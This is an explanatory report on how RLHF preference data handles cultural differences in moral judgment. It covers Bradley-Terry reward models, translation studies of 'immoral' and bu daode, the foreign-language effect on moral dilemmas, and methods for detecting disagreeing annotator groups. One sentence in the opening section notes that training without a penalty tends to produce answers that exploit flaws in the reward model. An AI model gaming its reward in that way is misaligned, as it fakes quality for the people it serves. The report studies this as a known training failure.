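# Cultural context in RLHF preference data and the transfer of moral intuitions across languages

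## How human comparisons train a language model, and what an implicit moral intuition is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards answers that people prefer. Annotators read two or more answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A model trained on their choices then answers people in dozens of languages, and some of the questions are moral, such as what someone owes a parent, whether to report a colleague, or how to turn down a guest. Annotators who grew up in different places sometimes disagree about such questions. Whether their choices reflect these differences, and whether the differences persist when the model answers in another language, depends on how training uses each choice and what kind of moral judgment a choice can contain.

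### From one choice to a trained model

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge body of text. They then fine-tune it on answers that people wrote, which teaches it to follow instructions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, explains that developers don't stop there because questions of politeness, tone and harmlessness rarely have one correct answer, and because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write the ideal one.

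Their running example comes from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on chatbot answers. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One candidate answer is "Jacob Zuma", and the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. The annotator chose the second. The record used for training contains only the prompt, the candidate answers, and which one the annotator chose.

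In an invented example with some moral content, a woman writes that her widowed father wants to move in and her husband is against it. Answer A suggests that the couple decide together what they can accept. Answer B tells her to take her father in and persuade her husband to agree. One annotator picks B because turning a father away feels shameful. Another picks B because it is shorter and ends with a clear plan. Both choices are recorded identically, as a preference for B over A.

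The next step turns many such records into a scoring rule, the reward model. Developers usually build it from a language model by removing the final layer, the one that outputs words, and putting in a layer that outputs a single number. To fit those numbers to the choices they need an assumption about how scores produce choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

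P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here x is the prompt, and A and B are the candidate answers. The term r(x, A) is the reward model's score for answer A as a reply to x. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any number to a value between 0 and 1 that can serve as a probability. The left-hand side is the chance that an annotator picks A.

If the two scores are equal, the chance that A is chosen is 0.5. If A scores one point higher, the chance is about 0.73, and if A scores three points higher, it is about 0.95. Adding ten to both scores changes nothing, since the formula uses only the difference between them. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Each record raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, and the adjustment is larger when the current scores made that choice unlikely.

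Finally, developers tune the language model itself. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its earlier version, because without it, training tends to produce answers that exploit flaws in the reward model instead of better answers.

The formula has no term for the annotator. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) draws annotators from a population but defines the reward as a function of the prompt and the response alone. Liu and colleagues note that this assumes every annotator shares one underlying preference mechanism. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, describes preference labels as judgments that people make under instructions, in a cultural context and often short of time. Any such influence on the choice that is missing from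 the training data is hidden context, and the annotator's culture is a prime example.

One common repair multiplies the score difference by a number β for each annotator's reliability. This helps account for careless annotators but does little to account for cultural differences. Lowering a positive β moves the 0.73 above towards 0.5 but never below it, so someone who firmly prefers the other answer is treated as a careless annotator who shares the majority's preference. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives each type of person a separate reward function, rᵢ(x, A) in place of r(x, A). The standard version omits the subscript i, so it gives each answer a single score even when groups of annotators disagree.

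In the standard set-up, the reward model's scores can still vary with culture, but only through the text. If the father's story is in Urdu or mentions Lahore, the prompt x is different, and the reward model can learn to score answers to such prompts differently.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It raises the language model's probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the earlier version of the model. It also uses the same Bradley-Terry assumption. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that DPO therefore inherits the problem of whose preferences count.

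Developers in 2026 mix human comparisons with other material. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes training aimed at the values in a written constitution, as well as crowd workers who do "preference selection". According to *Claude's new constitution*, Claude also ranks possible responses for training later models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents a public document of intended behaviour as a target for training and testing, with different techniques for different behaviours. An AI's ranking has the same form as a person's, so finding out whose judgment it contains means looking at the principles behind it and who wrote them.

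### Moral judgments that arrive without reasons

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, defined moral intuition as "the sudden appearance in consciousness of a moral judgment". The judgment comes with a feeling of good or bad, and the person is not aware of having weighed evidence or worked towards a conclusion. An implicit moral intuition is a quick judgment that something is right or wrong, made without stating a rule or a reason.

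Haidt's best-known illustration is a story about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately say it was wrong, then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding or emotional damage, remember that the story rules these out, and still say it was wrong. In an earlier study with Silvia Koller and Maria Dias, Haidt asked Americans and Brazilians about harmless but offensive acts, such as eating one's dead pet dog or cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Most participants agreed that nobody was hurt, yet they usually called the acts wrong. How much watching an act would bother them predicted their verdict better than how much harm they said it caused.

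Haidt also made a stronger claim, that intuitions usually cause moral judgments and that people mostly reason afterwards to defend them. He offered this as a plausible alternative, not an established fact, and the psychologist Cordelia Fine, in *Is the Emotional Dog Wagging Its Rational Tail, or Chasing It?*, challenged the small role it gives reasoning. The definition doesn't depend on who is right, because it requires only that people make some moral judgments from intuition.

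An intuition differs from an explicit norm and from a fact about a culture. Haidt's account of Orissa, a state in eastern India now called Odisha, can illustrate all three. "Only worshippers who have bathed may enter the temple's central courtyard" is an explicit norm, a rule that people can state and follow. "People in Orissa treat the head as the purest part of the body and the feet as highly polluting" is a fact about a culture, which anyone can look up. The intuition is the jolt that a person who grew up there might feel on seeing a guest walk in shoes into the room where the family keeps its deity. Haidt writes that an American visitor may know all the purity rules, but only in a shallow, factual way.

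A language model may likewise answer every quiz question about Orissa correctly and still favour replies that an Oriya reader would find offensive. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 375 papers on culture in language technology, accordingly lists knowing a culture and behaving in line with its values as separate capabilities.

According to Haidt, moral intuitions are both innate and learned, much like the ability to hear speech sounds. Infants can tell hundreds of these sounds apart, but they lose some of the contrasts that their own language does not use. Haidt argues that a culture similarly strengthens some moral intuitions and lets others fade. He began sorting the intuitions into categories in 2004, as Wikipedia's *Jonathan Haidt* recounts, and developed moral foundations theory with Craig Joseph and Jesse Graham. The theory's original five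 foundations are care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. *Adopting Basic Principles of the United Nations Academic Impact Initiative (UNAI)* traces the theory to a review of how virtues vary around the world, and adds that endorsement of the foundations differs between cultures.

On the face of it, a preference comparison suits implicit moral intuitions fairly well, because the annotator chooses an answer without having to explain why. Haidt cites evidence that making people search for reasons can temporarily change their attitudes, so a questionnaire that demands justifications may alter the attitudes it is meant to measure.

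An annotator's quick choice does not always reflect an intuition. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some annotators have no settled preference and answer only because the task requires it, while others form a preference on the spot from whatever is salient. Even consistent annotators may interpret the same criterion differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. In experiments on two datasets, dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. A difference between two groups' choices is therefore not by itself evidence that their morals differ.

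The annotator's intended role also matters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between annotators who apply the developer's own standard (the "extension" model), those who provide evidence about facts or a population's preferences, and those whose judgment has authority in its own right. Agreement between annotators is a sensible quality check if there is a single standard they should converge on. But if the developer wants to learn what a varied population prefers, discarding disagreement loses some of that information.

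### Acts, words and tone

Moral meaning can depend on culture in at least three ways, and they behave differently in a comparison.

People may judge the same act differently. In the survey behind *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), people in 90 societies judged how appropriate the behaviour was in 150 everyday scenarios. A good translator can translate a description of such an act without much loss, but the translated dataset still contains the original annotators' judgments.

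*Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?* notes that the everyday concept of "immoral" behaviour differs between Eastern and Western cultures, so the same moral word may cover different acts. Two groups of annotators who receive faithful translations of "choose the less immoral answer" may therefore be doing different tasks.

The same wording may also convey different degrees of respect or warmth to different readers. A reply that calls an older stranger by her first name sounds friendly to some and insolent to others, though its advice is the same. Linguists call the link between wording and social meaning indexicality. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) gives the example of "pop" and "soda", where the choice of word can mark a speaker as Midwestern. Translation can easily destroy this kind of meaning, because the translator has to choose new wording. Reward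 models are also prone to over-learning it. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), if most of the winning answers in a dataset share a polite tone, the reward model may give that tone extra weight even where it is irrelevant. That tone would be whatever the dataset's annotators heard as polite.

### Country and language as stand-ins for culture

Researchers cannot observe a person's culture directly in a dataset, so they use proxies. Language is the dominant proxy in multilingual work, according to *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026). Nationality is also common, and Zhou and colleagues found it in 36% of the 57 papers on culture that they surveyed. Both are practical choices because large value surveys are sorted by country and text always has a language, whereas beliefs and local circumstances appear only if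 somebody writes them down.

The language of a question doesn't identify the asker's culture. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* gives the example of a question in Spanish, which may come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. Prompting a model in a particular language also doesn't reliably make it draw on a particular culture. *CULEMO* (2025), a test of how well models predict emotional reactions in different countries, compared local-language prompts with and without the country's name. Naming the country raised GPT-4's accuracy by 21% in Hindi but only 1% in Spanish. In the 90-society study, models asked to predict people's ratings underestimated the variation between societies, even when the researchers repeated part of the test in local languages.

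Country labels are also coarse. In *Subjective socioeconomic status and income inequality are associated with self-reported morality*, which covers 67 countries, differences between countries account for only 4.4% to 12.3% of the variation in four moral measures. Most of the rest is between individuals, although the researchers suspect that their survey method inflated that part. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* similarly reports that the examples people gave of a value mostly varied more within countries than between them.

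Country still matters in RLHF. When comparisons from thousands of annotators train one reward model, individual quirks tend to cancel out, but a leaning shared across a country does not if most of the annotators live there, even when it is small compared with the differences between individuals within the country.

Native feedback is made up of judgments that people from a culture make in their own language, while translated feedback is made in one language and then translated into another for training. Language and country tend to vary together, so replacing English feedback from Americans with Urdu feedback from Pakistanis changes both the language and the people. If the trained model then behaves differently, either change could be the cause.

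Three questions need separate answers. Could preference comparisons capture culture-dependent moral meaning in principle, if the right people saw the right candidate answers? Do existing datasets capture any? Does what they capture affect a model's behaviour in another language? The questions are separate because even an ideal method of recording moral intuitions achieves little if everyone who used it lived in one city, and a rich dataset in Urdu may not change a model's answers in Arabic.

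## What translation does to moral judgment in people

The standard Chinese translation of "immoral" is *bu daode*, and by the usual tests it is a good translation. In *Immorality East and West*, Buchtel, Guan and colleagues (2015) checked it against dictionaries and official usage, then asked bilingual students in Hong Kong. Of the 16 students asked for their own translation, 15 wrote *bu daode*. Another 31 had to choose between *bu daode* and a word closer to "evil", and all of them chose *bu daode*. But when the researchers asked people in China which acts were *bu daode* and people in Western countries which acts were "immoral", the answers were strikingly different.

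### "Immoral" and *bu daode*

About 600 students in Vancouver, Melbourne, Hong Kong, Shanghai and Beijing completed the sentence "That person is really immoral. For example, he/she…". Stealing was the most common answer in Vancouver and Melbourne, and killing was among the ten most common in both cities. Mainland Chinese students almost never mentioned killing. In Shanghai the most common answers were littering and spitting on the street.

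A free list shows only what comes to mind first, so Buchtel and colleagues gave 480 other students the same 26 acts to sort. The choices were "immoral", "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word" and "not wrong at all". These are the shares who chose "immoral" for seven of the acts:

| Act | Canada and Australia | Hong Kong | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spitting on the street | 11% | 42% | 70% |
| Talking and laughing loudly in public | 2% | 14% | 60% |
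| Littering | 20% | 35% | 67% |
| Being disrespectful to one's parents | 30% | 59% | 74% |
| Cheating on one's spouse | 83% | 92% | 79% |
| Stealing | 83% | 72% | 56% |
| Killing a person | 81% | 75% | 42% |

In the last row, the 58% of Beijing students who didn't call killing *bu daode* all called it wrong but thought the term didn't fit. Buchtel and colleagues suggest that these students may see killing as a matter for the law, too extreme for a word about a person's moral cultivation.

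Suppose a developer translates the yes-or-no question "Is it immoral to kill a person?" for annotators in Beijing. The translator uses the dictionary word, and a second translator readily turns it back into "immoral". Some annotators answer no, and the English version of the dataset records that they don't consider killing immoral. Probably fewer than 58% would answer this way, since some would settle for "immoral" if they had no third option. Neither translator has made a mistake, but the English question means roughly "Is this seriously wrong?", while the Chinese one is closer to "Is this how an uncultivated person behaves?"

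To find out why people call an act immoral, Buchtel and colleagues had 128 Americans and 315 mainland Chinese rate how harmful and how uncivilised each act was. Among the Americans, the share who called an act immoral had a correlation of 0.92 with its harmfulness (1 is a perfect match) and 0.75 with its incivility. Among the Chinese participants, the correlation was 0.83 for incivility and only 0.27 for harm. They still rated the acts they called immoral as more harmful than the acts they called merely wrong.

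The two groups largely agreed about which acts were harmful (0.80) but hardly agreed about which were uncivilised (0.14). These figures are rough because they cover only 26 acts, but they suggest that an instruction to choose the "less harmful" answer would translate better between these two groups than one to choose the "less immoral" answer. However, the "less harmful" instruction would leave out much of what the Chinese participants condemned.

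Perhaps a different Chinese word would translate "immoral" better. Dranseika, Berniūnas and Silius (2018), in *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming*, asked people in the United States, China and Lithuania to list at least five immoral acts (*bu daode* in Chinese) or at least five "uncultured" ones (*bu wenming*). Killing appeared on 82% of the American lists of immoral acts and on one of the 57 Chinese lists. Seven of the ten most common *bu daode* acts were also among the ten most common *bu wenming* acts, compared with three in Lithuanian and one in English.

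They then tried two other possible translations of "immoral". People applied *bu lunli*, which concerns breaches of proper human relationships, to insults, adultery and neglect of one's duties to parents, and only two of its top ten acts were also on the American list. Four of the top ten for *bu hefa*, "unlawful", were on that list (killing, stealing, cheating and rape), but people also used it for traffic offences. None of the words they tested applies to the same range of acts as "immoral".

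The Americans in that study were online workers who averaged 34 years old. The Chinese participants who listed *bu daode* and *bu wenming* acts were recruited through universities and averaged 24, so age may explain part of the gap. It is unlikely to explain most of it, because Buchtel and colleagues found similar differences when they recruited paid online adults in both countries.

The difference also goes beyond vocabulary. Students in Hong Kong read the same Chinese question as those in Shanghai and Beijing, yet the acts they listed correlated more strongly with Melbourne's list (0.58) than with either mainland list (0.15 and 0.22). In a follow-up, *Moralization East and West*, Dranseika and colleagues described transgressions without using either word, and Chinese participants still treated breaches of convention as moral matters more often than Americans did. A better translation could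 therefore remove some of the disagreement, but probably not all of it.

### Judging in a foreign language

People may judge a moral dilemma differently because it is in a foreign language, even when every word has a good equivalent. *Your Morals Depend on Language* (Costa, Foucart and colleagues, 2014) demonstrated this with the footbridge dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless the reader pushes a heavy man off a bridge into its path, killing him. Psychologists call pushing him the utilitarian answer, because it saves the most lives, and refusing the deontological answer, because it respects a rule against killing.

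In the first experiment, 317 people in the United States, Korea, France and Israel were randomly assigned to read the dilemma in their native language or a foreign one. Of those who read it in their native language, 20% said they would push the man, compared with 33% of those who read it in a foreign language. A second experiment with 725 speakers of Spanish and English found a larger gap, 18% compared with 44%.

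People were more willing to push the man off the footbridge when they read the dilemma in a foreign language, whether that was English or Spanish. Native Spanish speakers were more willing in English (47%) than in Spanish (19%), and native English speakers were more willing in Spanish (40%) than in English (18%). Cultural norms associated with one language or the other therefore don't explain the result. Careless guessing doesn't explain it either. In the switch dilemma, where pulling a lever diverts the trolley towards a single victim, 81% chose to pull it in their native language and 80% in a foreign one. Guessing in the foreign language would have moved the second figure towards 50%.

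Costa and colleagues attributed the effect to weaker emotion, since words in a foreign language tend to stir people less. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015) tested this explanation in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*. They replicated the effect in Italian students (13% would push in Italian, 40% in English or German) and Chinese students (10% in Chinese, 22% in English). The Chinese students also rated their distress lower in English for both the footbridge and the switch dilemmas, but only the footbridge verdicts changed, and the drop in distress did not statistically account for that change.

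They proposed instead that a foreign language makes social and moral rules harder to recall. Children learn rules such as "don't push people" and "don't keep what isn't yours" mostly in their native language, and people recall memories more easily in the language in which they formed them. Since children learn no such rule against flipping switches, a foreign language should matter less in that case. Consistent with this proposal, German speakers were more willing to keep the cash from a lost wallet when the study was in English, although the case is not very emotional. The evidence is thin, though, because the wallet study had only 72 participants and the Chinese students rated their distress after giving their verdicts, which may have affected the ratings.

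Regional languages complicate both explanations. Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete (2026), in *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions*, describe research in which people who had learned Venetian in infancy gave more utilitarian answers in it than in Italian, even though the two languages stirred emotions equally strongly. *Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological* also reports the effect for regional languages. Weaker emotion can't explain the Venetian result, and a simple version of the norms explanation is hard to reconcile with it, since children presumably hear plenty of prohibitions in the language spoken at home.

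The effect matters most for preference data if it extends to ordinary moral intuitions, since few chatbot users ask about trolley problems. There are signs that it does. Hu and colleagues mention an experiment in which people judged acts such as consensual incest less harshly and less confidently in a foreign language. Geipel and colleagues cite similar results for jumping a queue and cheating in an exam.

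Pooled results are weaker. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined 46 samples with 9,672 participants. It found an effect of 0.32 standard deviations for dilemmas like the footbridge, where the person acting harms someone directly. By convention, 0.2 counts as small. For everyday moral judgments the effect was 0.12, which could not be distinguished from zero. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of moral-dilemma research, cites a meta-analysis in which even the effect for direct harm was below the threshold for a small effect.

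Reviewers also disagree about whether proficiency reduces the effect. *Not all bilinguals are the same* (Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura, 2022) found fewer utilitarian answers among more proficient speakers. *The foreign language effect on decision-making* (Circi and Russo, 2021) found that proficiency made no difference but the similarity of the two languages did. *Bilinguals on the footbridge* (Teitelbaum Dorfman, Kogan and colleagues, 2024) grouped 57 experiments by participants' self-rated proficiency. The effect appeared in 90% of the footbridge tests at intermediate levels, but results were mixed at high levels.

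The two preregistered studies by Hu and colleagues are consistent with that pattern. Their participants were native English speakers fluent in Spanish, and using Spanish rather than English made no difference to their moral decisions. In the first study, however, those working in Spanish took longer, felt less sure of their answers and changed them more often when asked again.

### What people in different societies share

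People in different societies still share some patterns of moral judgment. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected 70,000 responses, in 10 languages, to three dilemmas about sacrificing one life to save several. The same qualitative pattern appeared in every country. Its strength varied substantially between countries, and the variation was linked to relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. Because the dilemmas describe concrete acts, finding the same pattern across ten languages is some evidence that a moral question can keep its meaning in translation when it doesn't depend on a word like "immoral".

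Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse make a broader case for moral universals in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019). They argue that morality consists of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation, and they searched anthropologists' records of 60 societies for judgments of seven kinds of behaviour, including helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and respecting other people's property. According to a book by Whitehouse, quoted in Vridar's *universals of morality without god* (2024), 961 of the 962 recorded judgments were positive. The one exception, from a Micronesian island, concerned stealing openly.

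That is strong evidence that people nearly everywhere regard these behaviours as good. It is much weaker evidence of which should take priority when they conflict, and preference comparisons often depend on that priority. In the earlier example of the widowed father who wants to move in, both annotators may believe that one should help one's kin and be loyal to one's husband, and still choose different answers.

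The Chinese and American results are compatible with universals of this kind. Every Beijing student in the sorting study thought killing was wrong, and the two countries' rankings of harm were very similar. The two groups disagreed about which wrongs to call "immoral" and what counts as uncivilised.

### Consequences for annotation

A team that translates an English labelling task into Chinese may therefore be asking annotators about a different category. Back-translation won't catch the problem, because *bu daode* translates back as "immoral". Asking which of two acts is worse, or asking about harm and incivility separately, would at least show what the annotators disagree about. The same risk arises when a developer translates finished labels to train a model in another language.

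Because of the foreign-language effect, bilingual annotators who work in English may also judge some answers differently than they would in their first language. This is an inference, because the experiments above tested students and online volunteers, mostly on life-and-death dilemmas, and not annotators comparing chatbot answers. If the effect carries over to annotation, it is likely to be modest. By the usual conversion, Zhu and colleagues' figure for everyday judgments would turn an even split into about 55 to 45, and fluent annotators may show no shift at all. But averaging across annotators would not remove a shift they share, and the shift could be larger where an answer breaks a rule they learned at home.

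If people change their minds more often when working in English, as in Hu and colleagues' first study, a quality check that discards inconsistent annotators would also tend to remove those for whom English is a foreign language. Recruiting people from many countries doesn't guarantee the judgments they would give in their native languages. A Pakistani annotator who compares answers in English still draws on a Pakistani upbringing, but may not judge quite as they would in Urdu.

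## When two groups of annotators disagree: what a single reward score keeps

In an invented example, a woman asks a chatbot whether she should turn down a job abroad to care for her ageing father. Answer A favours taking the job, and answer B favours staying. 70% of the annotators come from a group whose members pick A with probability 0.9, and the other 30% from a group whose members pick A with probability 0.2. If the developer pools everyone's choices, A wins 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69% of the comparisons.

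Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 69% win rate means a reward gap of 0.80 in A's favour, because ln(0.69/0.31) = 0.80. The reward model applies that gap to everyone. Separate reward models for the two groups would give gaps of +2.20 and −1.39, so the pooled score understates how firmly the first group prefers A and gets the second group's preference backwards. The pooled gap is also smaller than the average of the two gaps weighted by group size, 1.12, because pooling averages how often people choose A, and that rate can't go above 100% however strong the preference.

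A population with no groups could produce the same data. If every annotator picked A 69% of the time, perhaps because they all found the question hard, a reward gap of 0.80 would describe each of them correctly. A million more comparisons would only make the 69% estimate more precise.

A developer could distinguish the two populations by looking at a second choice from each annotator. Suppose everyone judges two such conflicts between career and family, and the two choices are independent once we know the annotator's group. In the population with two groups, an annotator favours the career answer both times in 0.7 × 0.9² + 0.3 × 0.2² = 57.9% of cases, compared with 0.69² = 47.6% in the uniform population. But the developer can see this difference only if the dataset shows which choices came from the same annotator. The usual record of a prompt, the candidate answers and the winner doesn't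 include that information.

### What the pooled score measures

Besides culture, hidden context can include the day of the week or a labelling instruction that changed between batches. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats another from the pool. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs picked uniformly at random, and a reward model that can fit any set of scores.

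With only two answers, a single reward score follows majority rule, which ignores how much each person cares. Suppose that, on some scale of how much the advice matters to them, 60% of users would gain 1 from getting answer A instead of B, and 40% would lose 10. A wins 60% of the comparisons, although its average effect is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4. The comparison data would be the same if each person in the minority would lose 1,000.

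Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, so poorer students miss information they badly need in order to spare the majority a small annoyance.

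These examples assume that people always pick the answer they prefer. If people choose with the randomness that the Bradley-Terry formula describes, the data reflect some of the intensity of their preferences. Those who gain 1 from A would pick it only 73% of the time and those who lose 10 would almost never pick it, so A's share would fall to 44% and B would win. This correction is limited because strong preferences all produce choice rates close to 0 or 100%. If the majority gained 3 instead of 1, A would win again with 57%, even though its average effect would be −2.2. *The Sign Estimator* likewise shows that standard training can give too much influence to weak preferences and too little to strong ones.

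Pooling does less harm when the hidden context is ordinary carelessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if carelessness adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, the reward model ranks answers by their average value to people. Culture is unlikely to affect every answer equally, since it may matter a great deal for an answer about an ageing father and hardly at all for one about a spreadsheet. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from unlabelled comparisons, however many comparisons it has.

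In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) argue that average value is the natural target when one model has to serve everyone. They add that choosing the target is a social decision, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. An average also assumes that a loss of 10 means the same thing in both groups, and the groups' choices between answers can't establish that.

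With three or more candidate answers, the ranking of A and B can depend on what else is in the pool. Shirali and colleagues, who showed that DPO also follows the Borda count, give an example with two equally large groups and three answers, where raising the third answer's share of the pool from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. This small change is enough because those two are almost tied head to head. In a more realistic test, they estimated preferences from 1,519 questions in surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the ranking for 20% of the questions and the top choice for 9%.

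The Borda count can also favour bland answers. In another of their examples, one group strongly prefers long summaries, a second strongly prefers short ones, and a third mildly prefers medium ones. The medium summary ranks first, although it has the lowest average value. An answer telling the woman to "weigh what matters most to you" could win in the same way, even if neither group especially wanted it.

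### Finding the groups without labels

A developer may be able to detect that unrecorded differences between annotators affected the preference data, even when nobody recorded who the annotators were. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose reward models that give each answer a range of scores instead of one number. They tested these models on an Anthropic dataset in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the models were trained on the helpfulness choices alone, 77% when they were trained on the harmlessness choices alone, and only 53% when they were trained on both. The drop appeared even though the data did not record which instruction each rater had followed.

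For the job question, such a model might report a wide range of scores, so the developer would at least have a warning, but it wouldn't show which annotators preferred which answer. The width of that range is also only relative. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) points out that doubling every average score and every spread leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. It solves this by adding judgments of single answers against two fixed thresholds, which together determine both the average and the spread.

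Recovering the groups themselves is harder. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, proved that it can be impossible, even with infinitely many annotators, when each makes only one choice between two answers. Suppose half the annotators favour family duty in an answer and the other half dislike it equally strongly. Every comparison then splits 50–50, as it would if nobody cared about family duty.

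Asking annotators to choose among three answers at once can reveal a split that pairwise comparisons miss. Suppose answer A favours the job, B favours staying, and C proposes a compromise halfway between them. If all annotators are indifferent, each answer gets a third of the choices. If they are split into two opposed halves, A and B each get nearly half and C gets few. For instance, with a difference of 3 points between neighbouring answers, C gets about 5%. In both populations, every comparison between two of these answers comes out even.

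Chidambaram and colleagues adapt a theorem from econometrics to state when one choice among three is enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences. They assume that an annotator's score for an answer is a weighted sum of its known features, such as relevance or style, and that choices follow the three-answer version of Bradley-Terry. Four further conditions apply:

- Each annotator chooses from at least three answers.
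- The prompts and answers vary enough along every feature that annotators care about.
- Annotators' preferences are unrelated to which prompts and answers they see.
- Extremely strong preferences are sufficiently rare.

Multilingual data can easily break the third condition. If Pakistani annotators see Urdu prompts and American annotators see English ones, preferences and prompts vary together, and the theorem no longer applies.

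*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) reaches a similar result for a different family of models, in which people who like one answer may also tend to like another. Choices between two answers are not enough to identify these correlations, but choices of the best of three answers are.

Two-way choices can also be enough if each annotator makes many of them. However, Chidambaram and colleagues show that the number of suitably varied comparisons needed from each person grows with the number of features in the reward model, which makes this impractical for realistic models. Prior information about the annotators can help too. In a toy experiment, *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) recovered the preferences of two annotators from choices that weren't labeled by annotator. The number of annotators and the way they turned preferences into choices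 were built into the model.

This is consistent with the impossibility proof, which relies on equal groups with exactly opposite preferences. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) studies mixtures of two types of people under a weaker standard, which allows failures for a vanishingly small set of parameter values. An exact 50–50 split between opposite preferences is one such failure. But separating the groups in a dataset close to this case would still take a great many comparisons, and Liu and colleagues list recovery from sparse, conflicting comparisons as an open question.

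Chidambaram and colleagues also tried to find groups in practice, using an algorithm that sorts annotators into types while training a model for each. They first simulated people of two opposite personality types, each of whom made a single choice. After training on choices between two phrases, the best available model predicted the two types' choices with 52% and 55% accuracy, hardly better than guessing. After training on choices among three phrases, it reached 58% for both.

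A second experiment simulated 1,500 annotators from opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, each answering 32 questions. One ordinary DPO model had an average accuracy of 73.0%. Sorting the annotators into types without country labels raised this to 73.5%, and even training on the true country labels raised it only to 74.0%. The sorting algorithm may have found real groups, since it increased the margin by which models favoured the chosen answers, but knowing the group hardly improved predictions on these questions.

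The simplest remedy is to ask some annotators the same question twice. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, compare how often two different annotators disagree about a question with how often one annotator contradicts their own earlier answer. In the job example, two random annotators disagree 42.8% of the time, while one annotator contradicts their earlier answer 22.2% of the time. In the uniform population, both figures are 42.8%. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between the two rates measures the lasting disagreement between people, so a developer could estimate it by repeating a small share of the questions. Shirali and colleagues also show that linking pairs of choices by the same person is enough to partly correct DPO for disagreement between groups.

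### When annotators would accept several answers

A comparison also doesn't record whether the losing answer was acceptable. If a Malaysian annotator finds both answers about the father acceptable, the record still has a winner and a loser. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, looked for this problem in Malaysia, where even the date of independence has more than one reasonable answer, because Malaya became independent in 1957 but the federation called Malaysia was formed in 1963.

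The researchers collected discussions from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts and had a language model turn recurring topics into prompts about subjects such as religion, language and work. Models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google each answered every prompt, and participants weren't told which model wrote which answer. The 20 participants included Malay, Chinese, Indian and indigenous Malaysians. Three of them judged the answers to each prompt, marking each answer as acceptable or not and briefly explaining why. They could accept all three answers or none.

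For 85 of the 107 prompts in the final data (79%), two or more answers each had majority support, meaning at least two of the three participants accepted them. Participants accepted several answers in 70% of their individual judgments. For a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three accepted an answer with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. A system that kept only the top answer would discard the second, even though it also had majority support.

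The 79% is about what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. Chua and colleagues found that participants who accepted more answers didn't stray further from the majority. But an accepted answer needs the approval of only one of the other two participants to have a majority, which would happen by chance 88% of the time.

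The counts therefore show that people often find several answers acceptable, which a forced choice can't record, but not that the extra answers belong to different cultural perspectives. The evidence for that comes from participants' written explanations, and the study presents a few examples. The study assigned 20 participants to prompts at random, so it couldn't compare Malaysia's communities, and it didn't train a reward model on the results.

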